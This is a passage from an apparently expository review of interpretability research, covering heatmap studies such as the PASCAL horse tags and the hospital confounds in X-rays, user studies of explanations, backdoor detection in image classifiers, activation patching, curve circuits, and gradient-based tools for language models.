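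### The tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to make heatmaps for two image classifiers that both did well on PASCAL VOC 2007. This collection of 9,963 photographs was used for years to compare classifiers. One classifier was a deep network and the other an older type of model based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small image patches. For a photograph of a horse, the deep network's map covered the horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector model's map was brightest in the bottom left corner, on a small tag that named the picture's source.

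About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The pictures came from Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers of the PASCAL competition nor its participants noticed the tags for many years.

The heatmap gave only a location, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly reduced the Fisher vector model's confidence in "horse", while the deep network's output hardly changed. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's classification from "car" to "horse". This second edit is more convincing because the picture contained no horse. Several versions of LRP fail the randomisation tests, but here the method pointed to a real fault.

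The deep network also had a fault. It needed square inputs, so the software padded the photographs at the borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to treat this padding as evidence for "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues had looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing the fault. They found it only when a program grouped the heatmaps by similarity and those for aeroplanes formed unusually distinct groups. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

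*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* says that in extreme cases a heatmap of a single test image is enough to expose such a fault. That was roughly true of the tag, but specialists missed the padding even with many heatmaps to look at.

### Chest X-rays from three hospitals

The pneumonia example in the background section comes from *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained the networks using X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and kept X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network for an outside test. In the Mount Sinai set, 34.2% of X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in the NIH set.

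They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861 on the combined test set.

The paper's heatmaps highlight a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. These heatmaps came from a network that Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital, not from the pneumonia detector. The hospital network was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It did not need the token, since an average of 36 of the 49 regions in its map were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. The heatmaps therefore show that clues to the hospital are almost everywhere in an X-ray, but they can't show whether the pneumonia detector used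 them.

The evidence that it did came from test scores. A detector trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, where knowing the hospital is no help. In Indiana it scored 0.815. Zech and colleagues then assembled training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall 5% had pneumonia in every group, and only the split between the hospitals differed:

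| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more uneven the split, the better the detector seemed on X-rays from the two hospitals and the worse it did on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the gap between the last two columns is statistically significant in every uneven group. The experiment's conclusion does not depend on heatmaps.

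### Planted faults and a panel of testers

In cases like these, nobody knows how many other faults the heatmaps missed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, therefore planted faults themselves. They pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network trained on these images classified empty skies and bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

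One study compared maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that marked the whole background and nothing else. On the structural similarity index, where 1 is a perfect match, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad scored below 0.08. Against a more lenient target, which also accounted for each method's own map of the empty background, all 15 scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad came first with 0.98. The ranking depends heavily on the target, but most of the methods put weight on the background.

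Wrong labels were harder to detect. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network with 10% of the labels flipped, then compared its maps of the mislabelled photographs with maps of the same photographs from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so someone looking at the maps would have had little chance of spotting the wrong labels.

They then asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs of four dogs at a time, with the classifier's labels and heatmaps, and rated how ready it was for sale from 1 to 5. One classifier was normal. Another had been trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas and a road for pugs. Others had a randomised last layer or random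 training labels, and one was a normal classifier applied to breeds that were not in its training data.

The testers firmly rejected the last three, and said that they did so mainly because the labels were wrong. The background classifier was the real test of the heatmaps, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds and it could still label them correctly. These are the average ratings:

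| Heatmap | Normal classifier | Background classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models using attributions. This seems too strong for gradients and SmoothGrad. Users of those methods rated the faulty classifier 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than the normal one, although some would still have sold it. The conclusion fits integrated gradients, whose users rated the faulty classifier slightly higher. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so the odd backgrounds in the photographs may have made some testers suspicious.

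People can easily see when a classifier names the wrong dog breed. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely more on heatmaps in a task where they can't judge the label. This is often the case in medicine and lending, though few of the sepsis studies mentioned earlier connected their explanations to a treatment decision.

### Predicting what a model will answer

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its answers on new inputs. Hase and Bansal tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), using two models and students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

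In one version of the test, the forward version, each student went through four stages:

1. Study 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions.
2. Predict the model's answers for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. Study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. Predict the answers for the same new inputs again.

In the other, counterfactual version, students saw an input and the model's answer, and had to predict the model's answer for an edited copy of the input. They did this once without an explanation of the original answer and once with it. Hase and Bansal included as many wrong model answers as right ones so that students could not succeed by always giving the correct label.

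They compared LIME with three other kinds of explanation. Anchor gives a rule that almost guarantees the prediction, such as the presence of a certain word. The prototype method shows a similar known case, and the decision boundary method lists a series of edits that would reverse the answer. Without explanations, students were right 62.7% of the time for reviews and 70.7% for census data. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added, over both versions of the test:

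| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on census data was statistically significant (p = 0.014). With ten comparisons, at least one p-value that low would occur about 13% of the time even if none of the explanations had any effect, so the result is promising but not secure. The gain is plausible, though, because a weight for age or education means something on its own, which a weight for one word in a sentence often doesn't. The experiment was small, with 2,166 responses, and its margins of error of about 9 to 13 points were too wide to rule out moderate benefits from the other methods.

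In one of the failures, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and students had to predict its answer after three of the words had changed. The answer became negative. LIME had given each of the five words it listed a weight below 0.04, on top of a constant of 0.91, which gave no sign that the answer would change. After students had seen some kind of explanation, only 7 of 13 responses were right. LIME would give such small weights if several words were each enough to keep the review positive, just as either half of the wooden table was enough for the mug classifier.

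Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's answer. Higher ratings were not reliably associated with better predictions. For film reviews, one extra point was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. LIME and the combination of all four methods got some of the highest ratings, yet the combination hardly improved students' predictions on census data. Developers who ask users whether an explanation is clear may therefore learn little about whether it helps them predict the model's answers.

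### Recognising an abnormal network

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, left people out and asked whether explanations of a faulty network differ measurably from those of normal ones. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seed, and collected 24 abnormal ones. If $z$ is the abnormal network's map for a photograph and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the normal networks' maps, the anomaly score is

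$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

where $d$ measures how different two pictures look to a person. A score well above 1 means that the map differs from the normal maps more than they differ from one another. A method "detected" a network if its average score over 50 random ImageNet photographs was higher than that of every normal network.

Ten of the networks had been trained in unusual ways, for example on very noisy images, and every method detected at least nine of them. Most of these networks were also noticeably less accurate, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed a problem. The other 14 had subtler faults. Six contained a backdoor, a planted response to a small trigger in the image. Four had been trained on photographs with the category's number printed in the corner of some or all of them. The table gives the number detected.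 Caricatures are a form of feature visualisation that starts from a photograph.

| Fault | Guided backprop. | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor (6 networks) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Printed category number (4) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One category missing from training (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces blurred in training (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

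Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easy, and regard failure as strong evidence that a method is not sensitive enough. But detecting a missing category was harder than they suggest. With 1,000 categories, 50 random photographs have only about a 5% chance of including one from the missing category, and the network may work normally on all the others.

Their other test avoids this problem by mixing ordinary photographs with ones that bring out the fault, and checking whether the fault-revealing ones get higher anomaly scores. When the trigger was in the picture, integrated gradients separated the two kinds almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99. It had detected only one of the six networks from ordinary photographs. All four attribution methods did about as well with backdoors. For missing categories, most results were close to chance, even on photographs from the missing category.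 Heatmaps can therefore expose a backdoor quite reliably, but mainly when the person checking already has a picture with the trigger in it.

### Planted triggers and a blank map

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, tested attribution methods on such pictures. They trained a ResNet50 to respond to planted triggers. For example, it labelled any photograph with a smiley-face sticker "bullfrog", so a good heatmap for "bullfrog" should mark the sticker. They ran 16 methods from a standard software library on 100 photographs with stickers, and measured the average difference between each map and a correct map that was 1 on the sticker and 0 elsewhere.

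The comparison also included an edge detector and a blank map as baselines. Most methods usually beat the edge detector, but most lost to the blank map almost every time. Only occlusion often beat the blank map.

Casper and colleagues say a map can do worse than the blank one and still be informative, because a person may notice the trigger even if the map marks only part of it or marks other things too. They also say that beating the blank map is not a demanding standard, since a map with a single bright pixel on the trigger and nothing else would do it.

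The caveat deserves more weight than the single-pixel example suggests. A sticker of 64 by 64 pixels covers 8.2% of a 224 by 224 photograph. Suppose a map has the value $m$ on the sticker and an average size of $b$ elsewhere. It beats the blank map only if

$$0.082\,(1 - m) + 0.918\,b < 0.082, \qquad \text{that is, if} \quad b < 0.089\,m$$

A map that marks the whole sticker at full strength therefore loses if the rest of the map averages 0.1, even though anyone would see the sticker at once. The measure penalises faint noise spread over the picture, and gradient maps contain a lot of it. Denain and Steinhardt interpret the same results less harshly, saying that most methods could approximately locate the trigger.

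In a later version of the paper, Casper and colleagues scored each map by its correlation with the correct one, which ignores overall brightness, and added a second network. Occlusion was again the best method, and the only one that consistently beat the edge detector. Gradients, LIME and a few others beat the edge detector only slightly on average. Occlusion's success is therefore more robust than the result of the comparison with the blank map, though occlusion is also well suited to compact features such as stickers. Casper and colleagues note that it struggles with very small features, very large ones and combinations of several.

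They also tested methods for recreating a trigger without any photograph that contains it. Each of 1,000 people looked at pictures made by one method, or by all nine together, and picked the trigger from eight options. People averaged no more than 50% correct with any single method, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Feature visualisation in the frequency coordinates of the 2017 method showed no convincing sign of success. Another kind of image generator gave some of the better results when its images were optimised for the class score, and worse results when they were optimised for units inside the network. People could not reliably identify triggers that were a visual style, such as a jaguar-skin pattern over the whole picture.

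Planted triggers are probably easier to find than natural faults, because training creates a strong link between trigger and label. But the benchmark had only 12 triggers, and Casper and colleagues say it isn't clear how strongly failure on it counts against a method.

### Looking at the examples instead

A heatmap that reveals a fault only on pictures that already show it may add little to the pictures themselves. Casper and colleagues make this point about earlier debugging experiments, where a simple analysis of the training data could have served the same purpose. Casper has also argued more broadly that attribution shows little that people could not learn by examining how a model handles test examples and noting which features go with which answers. He adds that an attribution describes one input, so it is no guide to inputs of a very different kind.

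Lapuschkin and colleagues take the opposite view. The tags on the horse photographs went unnoticed for almost a decade, which they call clear evidence that observing a model's behaviour is not enough, but it may only show that nobody looked at the photographs. If a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag, a random 20 will include about four, and the chance that they include none is about 1%. Someone comparing them with photographs of cars could well have become suspicious. The blue padding supports their view better, because the software added it after loading the pictures, so people browsing the collection would never have seen it.

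One example from the X-ray study supports Casper. A network classified portable X-rays from Mount Sinai as coming from the emergency department or the wards with 100% accuracy. Zech and colleagues found out why by going through the images by hand. The two departments used different manufacturers' machines, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours and distinctive text.

Hase and Bansal's forward test comes closest to a direct comparison. Students studied the same examples first without explanations and then with them. LIME improved the accuracy of their predictions by 5.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9, and the changes for the other methods ranged from −2.6 to +0.9 points. Practice could only have inflated these figures, since the students answered the same questions twice. The results support Casper's view only weakly, because such wide margins of error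 don't rule out a real benefit of several points.

His claim about unfamiliar inputs is easier to support. Casper and colleagues used a program that searches for natural image patches that mislead a classifier, and found that pasting a picture of a cat onto an envelope could make a network classify the envelope as a carton. Few test sets contain a cat on an envelope, and a heatmap of an ordinary envelope would show no sign of the problem.

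Casper himself offers a counterexample. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues showed people which words mattered most to a text classifier's decision, and this helped them rewrite the text so that the classifier failed. The new failures were not in any test set, so the attributions helped people go beyond the examples they started with. But each search stayed close to an existing text, and the work took so much human effort that Ziegler and colleagues thought it would be hard to scale. People also relied on the attributions less than in most of the experiments above. They used them to choose which word to change next, then ran the classifier on the new text to see whether it failed.

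## Tests that intervene inside the network, and what they add

Rerunning a classifier on an altered text or photograph shows whether the change affects the answer, but not which units carried the effect. To find that out, researchers change something inside the network and let the rest run. They often describe this as moving from correlation to causation, but that is only partly fair to the older methods.

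### Which methods are correlational

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe recent work on the internal structure of networks as an attempt to get beyond "purely correlational accounts". They classify evidence with the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates three kinds of question:

- Association: do A and B occur together?
- Intervention: does changing A change B?
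- Counterfactual: in this particular case, would B have been different if A had been?

Evidence of association cannot settle a question about intervention, and evidence from interventions cannot by itself settle a counterfactual one.

The photographs that activate a unit most are evidence of association, because the researcher records which photographs go with high activations but changes nothing. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that simple drawings that contain only curves can raise the activation of one unit in the network InceptionV1 by up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Many of the photographs that activate this unit most show clocks, so someone who looked only at those photographs might call it a clock detector.

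Occlusion and LIME intervene on the input rather than inside the network. A trained classifier normally gives the same output each time for the same input, so covering the snow in one photograph shows how the output for that photograph would change if the snow were replaced with the chosen fill. SHAP with interventional removal works the same way. SHAP with conditional removal also reflects associations between features, so a monitor that the model ignores could get credit because it always appears with a keyboard.

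Feature visualisation also changes the input, and Olah and colleagues said it establishes a causal link. Olah was more cautious in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), where he compared the images to variable names in a computer program and said they give some, but not decisive, causal evidence about a unit.

So "correlational" is the wrong word for most of these methods if it means that nobody intervened. Joshi and colleagues do not name saliency maps when they use the word. They list attributions under a different common error, assuming that a sensitivity measured on particular inputs holds for others. The word is defensible in a narrower sense, because changing the input supports causal claims about how the input affects the output, but not about the computation between them.

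### Two networks that no input test can separate

Let $b$ and $f$ be numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how much bread and filling a photograph shows. Here are two tiny sandwich detectors:

$$S_{\text{bread-first}} = b - \mathrm{ReLU}(b - f), \qquad S_{\text{filling-first}} = f - \mathrm{ReLU}(f - b)$$

Both formulas give the smaller of $b$ and $f$, so the two networks produce the same score on every input. Occlusion gives them identical maps, and so do LIME and SHAP if they use the same altered copies. But the networks compute the score differently. The bread-first network starts from the bread and subtracts the output of a unit that is active when there is more bread than filling. The filling-first network does the same with bread and filling swapped.

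An internal test can tell them apart:

1. State what a unit does. For example, the subtracting unit lowers the score of bread without filling.
2. Predict how the score would change if that unit had a different activation, both on photographs where the unit should matter and on ones where it should not.
3. Run the network on each photograph, overwrite the unit's activation, and let the later layers run as usual.
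4. Compare the new score with the prediction, and with the effect of doing the same to other units.

Setting an activation to zero is called ablation. Copying it from a run on another input is called activation patching. If we ablate the subtracting unit in each network, the scores are:

| Photograph | Normal score | Bread-first, ablated | Filling-first, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete sandwich | 1 | 1 | 1 |
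| Bread only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Filling only | 0 | 0 | 1 |

We can tell the networks apart using the photograph of bread or the one of filling, but not the one of the complete sandwich, because both subtracting units are already at zero for that image. A researcher who used only complete sandwiches would conclude that these units do nothing.

The result also depends on what replaces the unit's activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, lists three common replacements: zero, the unit's average activation, and its activation on another input. Suppose a quarter of the photographs in a collection show only bread and the rest show complete sandwiches. The subtracting unit in the bread-first network then has an average activation of ¼. For a complete sandwich, replacing the unit's activation with zero leaves the score at 1, using the average lowers it to ¾,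 and using the activation from a photograph of only bread lowers it to 0. Occlusion results depend on the choice of fill in the same way, and SHAP values depend on the choice of baseline.

### Concept vectors

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues published in 2018, is an intermediate step because it examines activations inside the network but does not overwrite them. According to Leavitt and Morcos, the difficulty of quantifying saliency maps motivated TCAV.

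To test whether a zebra classifier uses stripes, a researcher collects photographs of striped things and a random set of other photographs. The researcher runs both sets through the network and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart from the activations $h$ in one layer. The direction $v$ at right angles to this classifier's boundary then stands for "stripes". For each photograph $x$ of a zebra, the method computes

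$$D(x) = \nabla_h S_{\text{zebra}}\big(h(x)\big) \cdot v$$

which is the rate at which the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly towards "stripes". The TCAV score is the proportion of zebra photographs for which $D$ is positive. In a layer with two units, a gradient of (2, −1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give $D$ = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so that photograph counts towards the score.

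Unlike a heatmap, this tests a property the researcher has named in advance, and the result can be negative. But the direction $v$ comes from association, so if all the striped photographs were taken outdoors and the random ones indoors, $v$ would point partly towards "outdoors". $D$ is also a gradient, so it predicts the effect of a tiny change that nobody makes. The score counts only the sign of $D$, so a photograph with a $D$ of 0.001 counts as much as one with a $D$ of 10.

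### Curve detectors read from the weights

The best-known attempt to explain units by examining the network's internals concerns a family of ten curve detectors in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves at a different orientation.

Cammarata and colleagues studied one of them, unit 379, in detail. It is active in about 11% of cases, usually weakly. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, according to whether they contained a suitable curve. Strong activations almost always went with curves, but these activations are rare. When the researchers weighted each level of activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total.

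They put the rest down to labelling errors and noise, and they had some evidence for this. The input to the unit is a weighted sum of activations in the layer before, so multiplying each activation by its weight shows how much it contributed. These contributions revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. Attribution is much less controversial over a single layer than over a whole network.

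Olah and colleagues then looked at the weights themselves. The curve detectors get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors one layer earlier. The weights connecting a simpler curve detector to a later one of the same orientation form a 5 by 5 grid. The positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them, so the later unit becomes active when the simpler one detects a matching piece at each point along the curve. The weights from simpler detectors with the opposite orientation are negative. The pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation from one curve detector to the next.

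To test this account, the researchers built a replacement by starting with all the weights at zero and setting them by hand to carry out the algorithm they had described. *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares the result with the trained units on drawn curves of many sizes and orientations, and the activations are similar. In a 2021 interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that a hand-written part can even go into the original network in place of the part it imitates. He said the largest circuit that researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters.

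No heatmap has had to pass a test like this. If the description had been badly wrong, the hand-written detector would not have detected curves. Its success shows that the described algorithm is enough to produce this behaviour, but the trained units may also use something else. Olah and colleagues acknowledge many smaller weights whose role they do not understand. The test on drawn curves also doesn't show how well the replacement works on photographs. A stricter test would put the replacement into InceptionV1 and compare the class scores on photographs with those from the original network and from the network with its curve detectors ablated. If ablation hardly changed the scores, matching the original scores with the replacement would prove little.

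Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later used sparse autoencoders to look for features spread over several units, and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in this family. The basic algorithm seems to be common, though. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a similar circuit in a vision transformer, where colour-contrast features feed a line detector, and line detectors feed curve detectors.

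### Hypotheses that an experiment can refute

Olah and colleagues argue that claims about circuits are falsifiable because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos called for the same standard across the field. They took the idea that networks depend on units selective for particular features and improved it in stages.

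The weakest version of the idea is that selective units are the "foundation" of how networks function. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. A slightly better version predicts that researchers will find selective units. This could turn out false, but finding the units would not show that the network uses them. An even better version predicts that ablating them lowers test accuracy.

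The strongest version states where accuracy should fall and by how much. Ablating units selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and the more selective the unit, the larger the reduction should be. It also names a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves by combinations of units. To test the rival, a researcher removes a direction $v$ of length 1 from the activations,

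$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

and checks whether this does more damage than ablating single units.

Predictions of this kind have failed. Leavitt and Morcos cite a language model with a unit that seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest ablated this "sentiment neuron" in 2019, the network still recognised sentiment almost as well. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues found that units in image classifiers that were selective for one category were no more important than unselective ones.

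But ablating one unit at a time can miss redundancy, just as covering one ingredient did with the "either" sandwich detector. In 2018 Amjad and colleagues ablated many units together and found signs that selectivity was mildly beneficial after all.

Ablation also damages a network that was trained with the unit in place, so Leavitt and Morcos trained new networks with a penalty on selectivity for categories. These networks did about as well as ordinary ones and sometimes better, which led Leavitt and Morcos to suggest that the selectivity of single units may be a misleading guide to how networks work. Their result shows that a network can do without this selectivity, but it doesn't show whether ordinary networks use it. Remove-and-retrain has the same weakness.

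### What a successful intervention leaves open

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models. They compared the wording of each claim with the evidence for it, and found that about half could be read as going beyond that evidence. They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable experiments. The figure is rough, since it depends on how they interpret verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates".

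A typical case begins with a researcher who patches a group of units, sees the output change, and calls the group "the" mechanism. The experiment shows that changing these units is enough to change the output. It does not show that the original behaviour needs them, or that no other group would have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions:

- Copy the group's normal activations into a run on an altered input, to see whether the behaviour comes back.
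- Copy the group's activations from the altered input into a normal run, to see whether the behaviour disappears.

The claim that certain units are necessary for a network's output is counterfactual, so it requires a model of what stays fixed. This is less of an obstacle for a network than for a patient, because a researcher can rerun exactly the same input with the units ablated. The difficult parts are choosing what to replace the units with and ruling out that other units compensate.

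Ablation is also harder to interpret when a unit responds to more than one thing. Olah and colleagues found a unit in InceptionV1 that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several units that mainly detect dogs. Ablating one of those units would probably affect cars as well as dogs, so a fall in accuracy on dogs would not show that the unit detects only dogs.

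Sparse autoencoders may separate such mixtures, but Joshi and colleagues point out that many different sets of features can reconstruct the activations about equally well. Automatic descriptions of the features can also score highly on random structure. The same evidence then fits several accounts of what is inside the network, as it did with the sandwich detectors. Joshi and colleagues also cite a circuit that explained a behaviour on the test inputs but was brittle on others. They list Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 review of the field's open problems among the works calling for more rigorous evaluation.

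### Gradients in research on language models

Activation patching is slow because each activation needs its own run, and a language model has a great many activations. *Attribution Patching*, a 2023 blog post by Neel Nanda, describes a shortcut that uses gradients. If $a$ is an activation on one prompt, $\tilde a$ is the same activation on a slightly different prompt, and $M$ is some measure of the output, then

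$$M(\tilde a) - M(a) \approx (\tilde a - a)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every activation at once. This applies the gradient method inside the network, and saturation can cause the same errors. Nanda calls the method useful but flawed, and recommends it for finding hypotheses to test more rigorously. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) takes a version that ranks the connections between components and extends it so that a component can matter at one position in a text but not at another.

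Attribution graphs apply similar ideas to one prompt at a time. The method in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) trains a more readable substitute for parts of a language model and traces how the substitute's features affect one another and the output. Like LIME, it explains a substitute model, but this one imitates the network's internal steps as well as its answers. The library *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of each feature on the others and adds "error nodes" for what the substitute fails to reproduce. Users can then set features to other values to check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. As Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says, the graphs only "(partially)" reveal the steps behind an output.

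Averaged gradients are the basis of the "Jacobian lens", which Anthropic introduced in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer $\ell$ it computes

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations in that layer at word position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list in the last layer at the same or a later position. The average covers positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ and then by the model's output weights gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. A high score means that activations like these tend to make the model produce that word, now or later. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of one photograph, while this average runs over unrelated texts, so it describes a general tendency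 and not the local slope on one prompt.

The researchers tested the lens by intervening. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" had a high score on the lens. When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" and left the other activations alone, the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, these swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs 88% of the time.

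In a stricter version, the researchers found activation patterns for concepts without using the lens, then split each pattern into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance. But when the researchers scaled both parts to the same size, swapping the lens part succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder in 5%. Some effect on the model's words was expected, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on words. The size of the difference is still good evidence that these directions carry most of what the model can report about a concept.

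*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* predicts that the lens will be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses and will produce many false positives. A forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, tested how often the lens recovers the model's most likely next word on 60 new prompts, and found it did worse than the comparison method at all 11 layers. This is only weak evidence against the lens, because GPT-2 is much smaller than Claude and the lens is meant to find words the model might produce later, not just the next one.
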